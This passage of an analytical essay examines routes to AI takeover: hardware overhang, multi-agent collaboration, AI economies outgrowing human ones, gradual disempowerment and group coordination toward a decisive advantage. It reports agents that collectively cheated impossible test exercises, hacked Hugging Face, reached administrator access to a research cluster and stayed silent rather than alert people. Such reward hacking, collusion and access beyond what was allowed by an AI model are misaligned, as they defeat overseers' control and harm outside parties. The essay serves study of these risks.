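Because these copies could work around the clock, 390,000 of them would work as many hours as about 1.6 million people with 40-hour weeks. How many people they could match in output depends on how much an AI has to write to do a person's work. If keeping up with one person took 100 tokens a second, because the AI had to reason at length and check its attempts, operations would become the tighter limit and only 80,000 copies could run. Even then, the developer would have a larger workforce than most companies as soon as training ended.

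### Falling costs per copy

The number of AIs running on the same chips can keep growing as developers learn to run each copy more efficiently. The 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of achieving a given test score suggests that this efficiency is improving quickly. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, well above the 13-fold average.

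Costs fall at very different rates on different tests. Epoch AI gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an analysis of two mathematics tests, in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.2-fold on the other.

Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's recent GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year. The rest must come mostly from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. Lower margins make AI cheaper for customers but do not let the developer run more copies. A small model that matches an older, larger one on a test may also be worse at other work. The number of equally useful AIs that can run on fixed hardware therefore probably grows less than thirteenfold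 a year.

*The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the newest models has meanwhile risen about 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Developers have used much of the efficiency gains to let each AI think for longer, so the first AI to reach a dangerous level of ability may need a lot of computing power per copy. There would then be few copies at first, but their number could grow quickly as developers found ways to get the same results with less computing power.

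### Whether an overhang exists now

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes months. The five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran other companies' models, or other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

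Very little of this hardware seems to be idle. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited how much customers could use its models at busy times, and OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for other products. By the autumn, a one-year contract for H100 chips cost 60 percent more per hour than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Old chips normally lose value, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says that Nvidia's six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than they had in January.

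The supply of computing power is also growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the amount manufacturers add each quarter has been doubling every nine months. The number of AIs this hardware can run may be growing faster than the number of operations it can perform. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for operations. Demand has so far absorbed the new capacity.

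Sotala's version of the overhang, an abundance of cheap hardware available once the right program arrives, therefore does not exist today. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that people can divert the hardware, and they can divert chips that are already in use. Renting one of Nvidia's most advanced chips cost $4.08 an hour in the spring of 2026. If each chip ran 2.4 copies, as in the example before the developer set half of the cluster aside, a copy would cost about $1.70 an hour. An AI that could replace a well-paid engineer would be worth far more than that, so its owner could outbid most current users. Rents would rise as more copies ran, until the chips for another copy cost as much as the copy was worth.

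A developer can replace the model on chips it already uses, without having to outbid anyone for them, so that hundreds of thousands of running AIs become more capable within days. This is probably the most likely way for many powerful AIs to appear suddenly while chips are scarce. The size of the jump would depend on how much better the new model is than the old one. If releases are frequent and each improvement is small, the whole population would improve in steps that people could observe.

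Idle hardware could still appear later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers may be planning for the same orders, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*. If they all expanded and demand then fell short, chips would become cheap. A software breakthrough during such a slump would be much closer to the scenario Shulman and Sandberg described.

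### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI showed what many AIs could do together. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

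OpenAI first asked some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Agents could send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. When training produced a better version of the model during the run, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

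The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages on the problem. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years of full-time human work, and each would have written about 41 tokens a second. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the total was $5 million, each agent would have cost less than $6 an hour.

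A search for a proof is unusually easy to divide among many agents. They can try many approaches at once, a failed attempt uses up only computing power, and a program can check a complete formal proof. If each agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right approach, 10,000 agents have a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But copies of one model may all miss the same idea. If there is a 50 percent chance that the model cannot find the right approach at all, adding copies cannot raise the chance of success above 50 percent. OpenAI's efforts to make the groups try different approaches would have reduced this problem.

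Judging by their messages, the agents also seem to have done much of the work separately. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message had only one recipient, at most about 5 percent of the pairs communicated. If all the agents had to agree on each decision, they would need to send far more messages, and each would spend more of its time reading them as the group grew.

Even here, some steps had to wait for others. The agents could use the Euler solution only after a smaller group had found it, and once they had the Navier–Stokes proof, it took another 17 hours to turn it into a form a computer could check. The run also does not show how much time the extra agents saved, because OpenAI did not report giving the same problem to 1,000 agents for ten times as long, a comparison that would test Sandberg's claim about 1,000 and 10,000 researchers.

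It is also unclear how much the agents benefited from work done elsewhere. OpenAI began after hearing rumours, which it later traced to unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models.

Many tasks would gain much less from 10,000 agents. The agents could not shorten a training run that has already started, make a crop ripen sooner or speed up a court's decision. In AI research, they would also duplicate some of each other's work and compete for chips to run experiments. An overhang would therefore give the hardware's owner the largest advantage in fields such as mathematics, programming and finding software vulnerabilities, where agents can work separately and test their results on a computer.

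### Why overhang counts as an individual route

A hardware overhang leads directly to a population of AIs, yet Sotala lists it under individual takeoff. This makes sense if one project has the software before anyone else, because all the new AIs then come from a single program and the project that controls it gains the power of the whole population. In a collective takeoff, by contrast, separate AIs become powerful by dealing with each other. The spare hardware might also be used to run one AI that thinks much faster, rather than many AIs.

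However, whether an overhang leads to an individual takeoff depends on who controls the hardware and whether the copies share the same aims.

| | Copies share aims | Copies have different aims |
|---|---|---|
| One project controls most of the hardware | The population acts as one power | The project has a huge workforce but may struggle to keep it united |
| Many owners control the hardware | The copies might cooperate across their owners' boundaries | Many separate AIs compete or trade |

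No AI project currently controls most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. A laboratory that developed a powerful AI could quickly run copies of it on all the chips it already rented, but to run many more it would need the agreement of cloud companies, some of which develop competing AIs.

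Computing power is also spread fairly evenly among the leading developers. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of each developer's computing power for December 2025, and the number of copies each could run, at 2.4 copies per H100-equivalent, if it stopped all other work.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Copies in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 4.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 3.8 million |
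| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 2.9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 2.4 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 1.5 million |

If all five had equally good software, the largest population would be less than three times the size of the smallest. So an individual takeoff would require one developer to keep the software to itself long enough to use its advantage. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If powerful AI spread at a similar pace, its first developer would have about half a year before other hardware owners could run large populations too, perhaps less if another leading lab was close behind.

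The aims of the copies could matter as much as who owns the chips. Two companies in a dispute may both use copies of the same model, and each copy normally works for the company that instructs it, so the copies are divided even though they come from one program. But if training had given every copy the same hidden goal, ownership would be a poor guide to who held the power. Whether such copies would act as one agent depends on how well they could coordinate.

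## AIs that trade with one another and outgrow the human economy

AIs could also gain power together while working for different owners with different aims. In a collective takeoff, they trade with people at first and then mostly with each other, until their economy outgrows the human one. The argument for this scenario starts from doubts about how much any one mind can achieve alone.

### How much a single mind can do

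The writer Magnus Vinding treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In Sotala's summary of his argument, people owe this ability to many kinds of tools. These include parts of the brain and body, such as the processes that recognise faces and the vocal cords, as well as physical devices, ideas learned from other people, and the services of an economy in which nobody could make even a pencil alone. Vinding thinks that without the knowledge of earlier generations, thirty people would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees do.

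Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls it a false analogy to say, as people often do, that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have symbolic language and improve on their ancestors' technology. Nobody can repeat the leap from no science to modern science, because later discoveries can only add to what people already understand. Early humans could probably have learned physics, but they had no culture to teach it to them. If culture explains most of human power, a better "brain" in one machine would not by itself bring a similar leap.

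This is a good argument against expecting much from an AI that starts with nothing. But developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a new AI starts with much of what human culture has recorded. It still lacks factories, money, legal rights and people willing to cooperate with it. Vinding's argument is strongest here, because an AI cannot get these things just by reading.

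Vinding also uses chess to question how far AI could rise above the best humans. Magnus Carlsen's highest Elo rating was 2882, about 2,500 points above an early beginner's, while estimates put the best possible player at around 3600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores only about 1.5 percent against them, so in a struggle for power, a side that falls only slightly short of perfect could still lose almost every time.

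Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Naam's example of Intel, which designs new chips on computers that contain its earlier ones. Intel has been improving its own tools for decades without explosive growth. Even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy, so Vinding thinks that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can.

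### Specialising instead of improving everything

J. Storrs Hall made a similar argument in "Engineering Utopia", a 2008 workshop paper that Sotala discusses. While one AI is improving its own software, the rest of the economy is improving software too, so the AI would gain more by concentrating on what it does best and buying everything else. Suppose ten AIs each need advances in ten fields, and each advance takes one AI a year. Working alone, each would need ten years. If each took one field and they exchanged results, they would all have the ten advances after one year.

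Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at making everything. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, which means that each side gains by concentrating on the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods. In the following example, an AI and a human workshop can each spend a week on designs or on machine parts.

| Producer | Designs in a week | Or parts in a week | Designs given up for each part |
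|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Human workshop | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

If both split their time equally between designs and parts, the AI makes 50 designs and 10 parts, and the workshop makes 1 design and 5 parts. Suppose instead that the workshop makes only parts, while the AI spends three quarters of its week on designs. The AI then has 75 designs and 5 parts, and the workshop has 10 parts. If the workshop trades 5 parts for 10 designs, the AI ends up with 65 designs and 10 parts, and the workshop with 10 designs and 5 parts. Both have as many parts as they did with the equal split, and more designs.

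Hanson argues in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001) that people who write about the future often underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. ("Autarky" means self-sufficiency.) In the past, smaller, isolated regions grew more slowly than larger, connected ones. To overtake the world on its own, a group would need a technology that it could keep improving without outside advances and that would be enough by itself to let the group take over. Hanson knew of no such technology.

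Hanson suspected that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone built a single program with broad, human-like knowledge. He was wrong about how general a single program could be, since each language model has such knowledge. But he may still be right that the owner of such a program cannot do without suppliers. Developers of language models still depend on the wider economy, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware.

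Specialisation can also reinforce itself. *Where Does Intelligence Reside?*, from Asimov's Addendum, cites the economist Allyn Young's 1928 argument that when one firm specialises, it lets others specialise too. For instance, a company that only tests software can exist once enough other companies would rather buy tests than run their own.

Hall's argument is weaker if AIs can copy each other's skills, because an AI could then buy a skill once instead of trading for its results every week, though owners might refuse to sell their best software. Two copies of the same model with the same equipment would also have no comparative advantage over each other, but they could still save time by dividing up new research, as in the example of the ten fields.

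### From trading with people to trading with each other

Hall nevertheless thought a community of AIs could take off, because fast AIs would find it more convenient to deal with each other than with people. Sotala imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. Another AI of the same speed could do what feels to them like an hour's work in 3.6 seconds. If the AI hired a person who took an hour over the task, the wait would feel like a thousand hours, or about six weeks.

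The delay matters most when later work depends on the result. If a project has twenty such tasks in a row, AIs can finish it in 72 seconds. If a person does one of them, the project takes over an hour, about fifty times as long. The AIs could do other work while they waited, and many customers would not mind an hour's delay. But in markets where the first to respond gets the business, a firm that kept a person in the process would lose to one that did not.

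AIs are still far from being a thousand times as fast as people. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents each wrote only about twelve times as fast as people speak. They also worked like employees of one firm, so their success is little evidence of how well AIs with different owners would bargain, keep agreements or detect fraud.

Researchers could test Hall's argument directly by giving AI agents their own budgets and letting them choose between human and AI suppliers of the same quality. If the agents paid more for speed as their own thinking got faster, that would support the argument. Outside the laboratory, researchers could track the share of AI agents' spending that goes to other AIs.

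Hall suggested that an AI community might grow from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade. That is a 167,000-fold increase, or a little over 17 doublings of about seven months each. At a steady pace, the numbers would look like this:

| Years | Human equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 2.5 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 12 million |
| 7.5 | 250 million |
| 10 | 5 billion |

Halfway through the decade, the community would be able to do as much work as the people of one very large city. It would add about 95 percent of its final size in the last two and a half years, so people who judged the danger by its current size would have little time left to act once it looked large.

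The pace is fast but not outlandish, since Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. If each H100-equivalent ran 2.4 copies around the clock, as in the overhang example, 5 billion human equivalents would need about 500 million H100-equivalents. That is 25 times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, and the number would be higher if a copy got less done in an hour than a person. Limited electricity and chip factory capacity could also slow the growth well before it reached Hall's figure.

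Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers the objection that countries that trade extensively grow together as a bloc rather than individually. By the same reasoning, people would share in the growth of an AI community that traded heavily with them. But AIs that traded mainly with one another could form their own bloc and leave people behind. If that bloc started with 1 percent of world output and doubled its output every seven months, while the rest of the economy doubled every 16 years, it would be the larger of the two after about four years.

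Hall did not think people could supervise a community like this in real time. New ideas could spread through it worldwide within minutes, so its behaviour would depend on which ideas caught on. Hall is optimistic about this, and in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* expects AIs to become more honest and more moral than people. The community might not act as one power, since even AIs that traded only with each other could remain rivals.

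### When machines raise wages and when they lower them

Machines can complement human work or replace it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson pictures tasks as a landscape, with those that people do best on high ground and those that machines do best under the sea. As machines improve, the sea rises. Machines take over the newly flooded tasks but make the remaining human tasks more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, for instance, saddle makers earned less, but machinists and car designers earned more.

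So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. Hanson thinks this could change suddenly if machines became almost as good as people at a great many jobs, because a small further improvement would then let machines overtake people in all of them.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts this into a standard growth model:

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

*Y* is the economy's output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of human labour, *H*, and *U*, the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it.

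At first, intelligent machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds them and *U* is zero. Wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Once the machines are cheap enough to compete with people, investors build them until the machines earn no more than other computers. Wages then fall as fast as the price of the machines. In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves by 1 percent a year.

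| Case | Output doubles every | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| No intelligent machines | 16 years | rise with output per person |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months | halve every two years |
| People keep a small group of jobs | 27 months | rise with output per person |
| Machines can do every job, and extra inputs raise output more | less than 6 months | halve every two years |

The third case depends on customers who insist on being served by a human, perhaps as a sign of status. Hanson represents this by letting the exponent for human labour fall from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Everyone's wages could then rise very quickly, but only if people kept spending a constant share of a rapidly growing economy on these services.

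In the second case, wages would fall to about a thirty-second of their original level in ten years, while world output grew about 90-fold. People who lived on wages alone would be destitute, but anyone who owned a constant share of the world's capital would become about 90 times as rich. Workers who also owned shares or land might hardly notice the loss of their wages.

Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, a report on a 2009 workshop where Hanson spoke, also concludes that everyone will need some capital. In its example, a human-level AI costs $1 million in 2020, $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040, which means the price halves about every year. If it halved every two years, as Hanson assumes, the fall from $1 million to $1,000 would take twenty years, so people would have about twice as long to acquire capital.

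Hanson's model can also produce a quick transition even when technical progress is slow. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years.

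In the second case, the population of intelligent machines would double about every ten months and take 15 years to grow from 30,000 to 5 billion, compared with ten years in Hall's scenario. Hanson regards his assumptions as conservative, and for the most part they are, because economic growth does not speed up technological progress in his model. When he lets technology improve with practice instead, replacing a small part of human labour is enough to make growth accelerate without limit. But the model also assumes that new machines and factories are ready at once and never wear out, which makes growth unrealistically fast.

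Hanson finds some support in history. World output doubled about every 900 years when most people farmed and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era, roughly 60 times as fast. The earlier change from hunting to farming sped up growth about 250-fold. Another jump of 60-fold to 250-fold would cut the doubling time to between three months and three weeks. We can't tell from two jumps whether a third is coming, but growth has twice become much faster than people were used to.

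In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) think it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive, and they consider scenarios ranging from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Vinding thinks AIs would need people for a long time because so much human knowledge is tacit. According to *Tacit knowledge and future work debate* (2019), the term goes back to Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. An experienced oil rig worker knows how to turn the right valves but might not be able to write instructions that a newcomer could follow. Vinding argues that people can learn most tacit knowledge only by trial and error, so anyone who wants to expand the economy has to work with those who already have it.

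Economists once used tacit knowledge to mark the limits of automation. In an influential 2003 paper, David Autor and colleagues argued that machines could do routine tasks, whose rules people can state, but not tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do*.

Sotala replied in 2017 that tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which machine learning does well. DeepMind's AI had already made Google's data centres 15 percent more power-efficient, even though Google had strong reasons to optimise them earlier. Where the AI lacked information, DeepMind could ask for more sensors. Firms can also reorganise work so that the old know-how no longer matters. For example, Amazon's warehouses arrange goods in an order that makes little sense to people, and software tells the workers where to go.

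Later progress has mostly supported Sotala's view. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes systems that learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, and others that learn from the data of whole vehicle fleets. But an AI can learn only from what somebody records. It will probably learn the know-how of call centres long before that of small repair shops, and some workers may refuse to be recorded if they expect the resulting AI to replace them.

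If Sotala is right, however, Hall's argument is also somewhat weaker. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could plan a whole economy centrally, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people who cannot pass it all on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formalise this with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its branches. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the business does best when they also own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what their customers want.

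AI changes the result by making local knowledge easy to transfer. Suppose a manager's extra effort is worth a fifth as much without headquarters as with it. Under Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's assumptions, central ownership is then certain to be better if running both cafés together makes that effort more than 1.6 times as productive. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find that early evidence is largely consistent with these predictions.

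The easier knowledge is to copy, the less AIs need people, but also the less they need to trade with each other. One large company could collect the knowledge and use it internally, which would look more like an individual takeoff. A collective takeoff is most likely if AIs can learn what people know but still have reasons to stay separate, such as secret software, scarce equipment or laws that limit the size of firms.

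### Work that has to happen in the physical world

Sotala concedes that a fast AI gains little by avoiding people when it needs something manufactured. A steel part takes the same time to cool whether an AI or a person ordered it. A commenter on Sotala's post argued that slow manufacturing and transport rule out a takeoff within minutes or days, and that a takeoff might take several decades if progress depends heavily on physical experiments.

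The podcast Justified Posteriors describes a recent model that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In this model, output and wages level off even if AI grows without limit. If every product needs some physical work, extra intelligence eventually adds little output without more physical work. The conclusion depends on the physical sector staying hard to automate. In Hanson's model, where machines can do every job, growth does not level off.

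Physical work could pay very well for a while. If AI made engineering designs almost free, factories would have more designs than they could build, and people able to build them would be scarce. By Hanson's reasoning, these people's wages should rise until robots can do their jobs. High wages for electricians and machinists would therefore not prove that people will stay useful.

prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, describes how the period might end. At first the AIs are few and buy what they cannot make, such as computers. Later they learn to make computers themselves, and better ones, and they go on in this way until people have nothing left to sell them. Each step still needs land, materials and a factory, which takes time to build however fast its designers think. The AIs might have to keep paying people for land and minerals long after they had stopped paying for work.

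### What gains from trade do not guarantee

Comparative advantage ensures that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the gain is large. Suppose that the AI in the two-good example learns to make 400 parts a week instead of 20. It now gives up only a quarter of a design for each part it makes, so it will trade at most 2.5 designs for the workshop's 10 parts, down from 50. The workshop still gains slightly, because it could make only 2 designs in the same time. If its workers needed the equivalent of 3 designs a week to live on, trade would no longer support them.

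Buying the parts saves the AI at most half a design, or about 50 minutes of its week. If ordering the parts, checking them and settling disputes took longer than that, the AI would do better to make them itself. Hall's separate AI economy could therefore arise without any hostility, if AIs stopped trading with people because the trade took more time than it saved.

The theory also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Hanson thinks it will, because people rarely fight those they are closely integrated with. Short and tall people trade, make friends and marry, so nobody expects a war between them. He concludes that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate humans. This is reassuring about the early stages of Hall's scenario, when AIs and people depend on each other, but much less so about the last stage, when the AIs have stopped dealing with people.

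prhodes accordingly makes peaceful trade conditional on AIs that respect human property and people who recognise the rights of AIs. Laws could protect people who no longer have anything to sell, provided that the AIs could not change those laws. Vadim Kosoy, another commenter on Sotala's post, expects an AI to cooperate only until it has prepared a better alternative. By then it might also hold far more than an equal share of power, since power is distributed very unevenly among people too, and an AI with political skill could seek office or followers.

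### How firms and states could hand over control

AIs could come to run the economy even if they don't prefer to trade with one another. Sotala lists this as the gradual route. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes a hypothetical battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, then its workers with robots, and then its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each decision raises profits. By the end, nobody in the company wants anything from it except profit, and it is less connected to the people the economy is supposed to serve.

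Fear of expensive mistakes could slow this down. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million. But Sotala's book chapter points out that firms have continued to trust software with enormous sums. Start-ups have less to lose than established companies, so they might take risks that their larger competitors avoid. If the start-ups succeeded, the larger companies would have to follow or lose business.

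The law may not require a human in charge either. Sotala describes a proposal by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which someone registers an American limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI decides, and then withdraws. The AI would then control a company that can own property and sign contracts. Hall's scenario needs something like this, because an AI whose earnings all go to its owner cannot build up wealth of its own.

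States have similar incentives. Armed forces want drones that keep working when an enemy jams their communications, and air combat is already close to the limits of human reaction times. Sotala notes that the US military has sought to have people supervise and intervene if something goes wrong, rather than approve each action. With some missile defences, a supervisor has only seconds to overrule the computer. A government might expect to lose to faster rivals if it insisted on more time for human judgement.

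In a paper quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI poses a substantial risk, whether or not AIs coordinate to seize power. They expect people to lose influence because machines will outcompete them in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship. Governments and companies now depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to consider what people want. That reason would weaken as machines took over these roles.

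This gradual transfer could take decades, with people approving every step. Unlike a collective takeoff, it doesn't require AIs that think much faster than people, research that speeds itself up, or a separate AI economy. People would have many chances to stop, but the firm or country that stopped first would fall behind. In a collective takeoff, the AIs' own growth sets the pace, and the largest changes could come within a few years.

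The gradual route could also make the faster one easier. An AI community that had to build its own factories and win legal rights from nothing would need a long time to separate from the human economy. But if companies had already given AIs control of their factories, purchasing and bank accounts, the AIs could start trading mainly with each other by choosing different suppliers.

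## When many AIs amount to one power

A community of AIs could come to control most of the world's factories, money and weapons, even if each member controlled only a small part. People might then be as powerless as if a single AI had taken over. But a group has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) only if its members can act together. For example, the world's soldiers together have enough weapons to overthrow every government, but they don't have a DSA because they serve different states and have no way to agree on a plan.

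### Where one AI ends and a community begins

The number of AIs is not always clear. Sotala, blogging as xuenay (2016), imagined AIs that share information so freely that several can process the same data at once. The difference between many collaborating AIs and one AI with many parts is then arguably a matter of degree. As a rough measure, Sotala's 2019 book chapter suggests comparing the amount of communication between the AIs to the amount of computation each does internally.

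By this measure, today's agents are still quite separate. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. Sotala adds that the distinction makes more sense if each AI has developed its own concepts and must interpret what the others send. Copies of one model start with the same concepts, but models from different developers may not.

Sotala expected AIs to share goals mainly if one actor had built them all. Even if none of them were superintelligent, these AIs might coordinate better than any human group and put their group's interests above any individual interests they had.

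### What acting together requires

A group needs four things to act as one power:

- common aims, or bargains that the members can enforce on each other
- communication, or some other way to settle on the same plan and the same moment
- a way to stop members from defecting, for example by warning people
- a way to divide the gains that satisfies every member strong enough to wreck the plan

A community of AIs has a DSA if it could meet these conditions and its combined strength would be enough to dominate the world. Not every AI has to join, as long as those that do are strong enough to defeat everyone else.

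Preventing defection gets harder as a group grows, because one informer may be enough to expose a plot. The table shows the chance that at least one member warns people if each decides independently.

| Members | Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of warning people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,200 | 11% | 70% | over 99.9% |

A million AIs with varied characters could hardly keep a secret, because each would decide independently whether to warn someone. Copies of one model do not decide independently. If nothing in the model's training would ever lead it to warn anyone, a million copies would keep the secret as reliably as one.

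### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 showed how far AI agents can already meet these conditions. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from the ExploitGym test and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident for METR and Redwood Research.

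The agents had a common aim because many of them had the same problem. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ajeya Cotra*, that an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these exercises looked for a way to pass anyway. Within four hours of setting up a message board, they had a cheat that would have worked on every exercise. But they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they got their answers, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grading.

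The agents organised themselves quickly, with more than 50 joining the board within a few hours. The 1,200 agents eventually sent over 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out about 10 percent of all assignments made while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Shared resources had "owners", and agents could veto risky plans or tell each other to wait. When one agent proposed emailing researchers to ask for private data, another vetoed the idea and the first dropped it. Agents mostly obeyed vetoes, but they also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

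Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective". Many of them believed they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One such agent still had a large budget for its task when others pressed it to volunteer. It concluded: "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to an experiment, asked for two more hours to work on its own task, and then went through with the experiment under pressure. Partly because of these volunteers, the group reached results that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time.

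Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 percent joined it. A search of the records of the agents' reasoning and actions found about six cases in which an agent considered notifying people, but none of them did so. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out, according to a passage that a commenter quotes below LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

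The absence of informers is less conclusive than it looks. Even if each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 400 chance of warning someone, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none did. The 1,200 were also not a random sample, because most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the board, and those that did were usually already looking for ways to cheat. Patel says OpenAI had also been training a model since May to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying, which may explain some of the teamwork.

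The agents' bargain was also unusually easy to strike. A cheat is just as useful to each agent however many others have it, so they had nothing to divide. Agents that wanted control of the same factories or territory would have to settle who got what.

The group was far too weak for a DSA, because it ran on other people's computers. On 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators of the attack that investigators had identified, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. But according to Cotra, OpenAI's report indicates that agents based on a different model later found the old messages and built on them. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI shut them down soon afterwards. A community of AIs may therefore keep what it has learned even after it loses most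 of its members.

OpenAI set limits on the investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, had seven questions to answer about a fixed period, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not question the internal model that did most of the work. They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt (2026) estimates accounted for about 5 percent of the agents' activity. In one case, an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

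### Four kinds of AI community

Copies of one model under one owner can meet the four conditions most easily. They start with the same aims and can communicate over their owner's network. If they all want the same result, they have little to divide among themselves. A large and capable enough group of copies would have a DSA. It would belong to the owner if the copies were loyal, and to the copies themselves if they shared a hidden aim. The copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the others, and a developer that catches one plotting has good reason to suspect them all.

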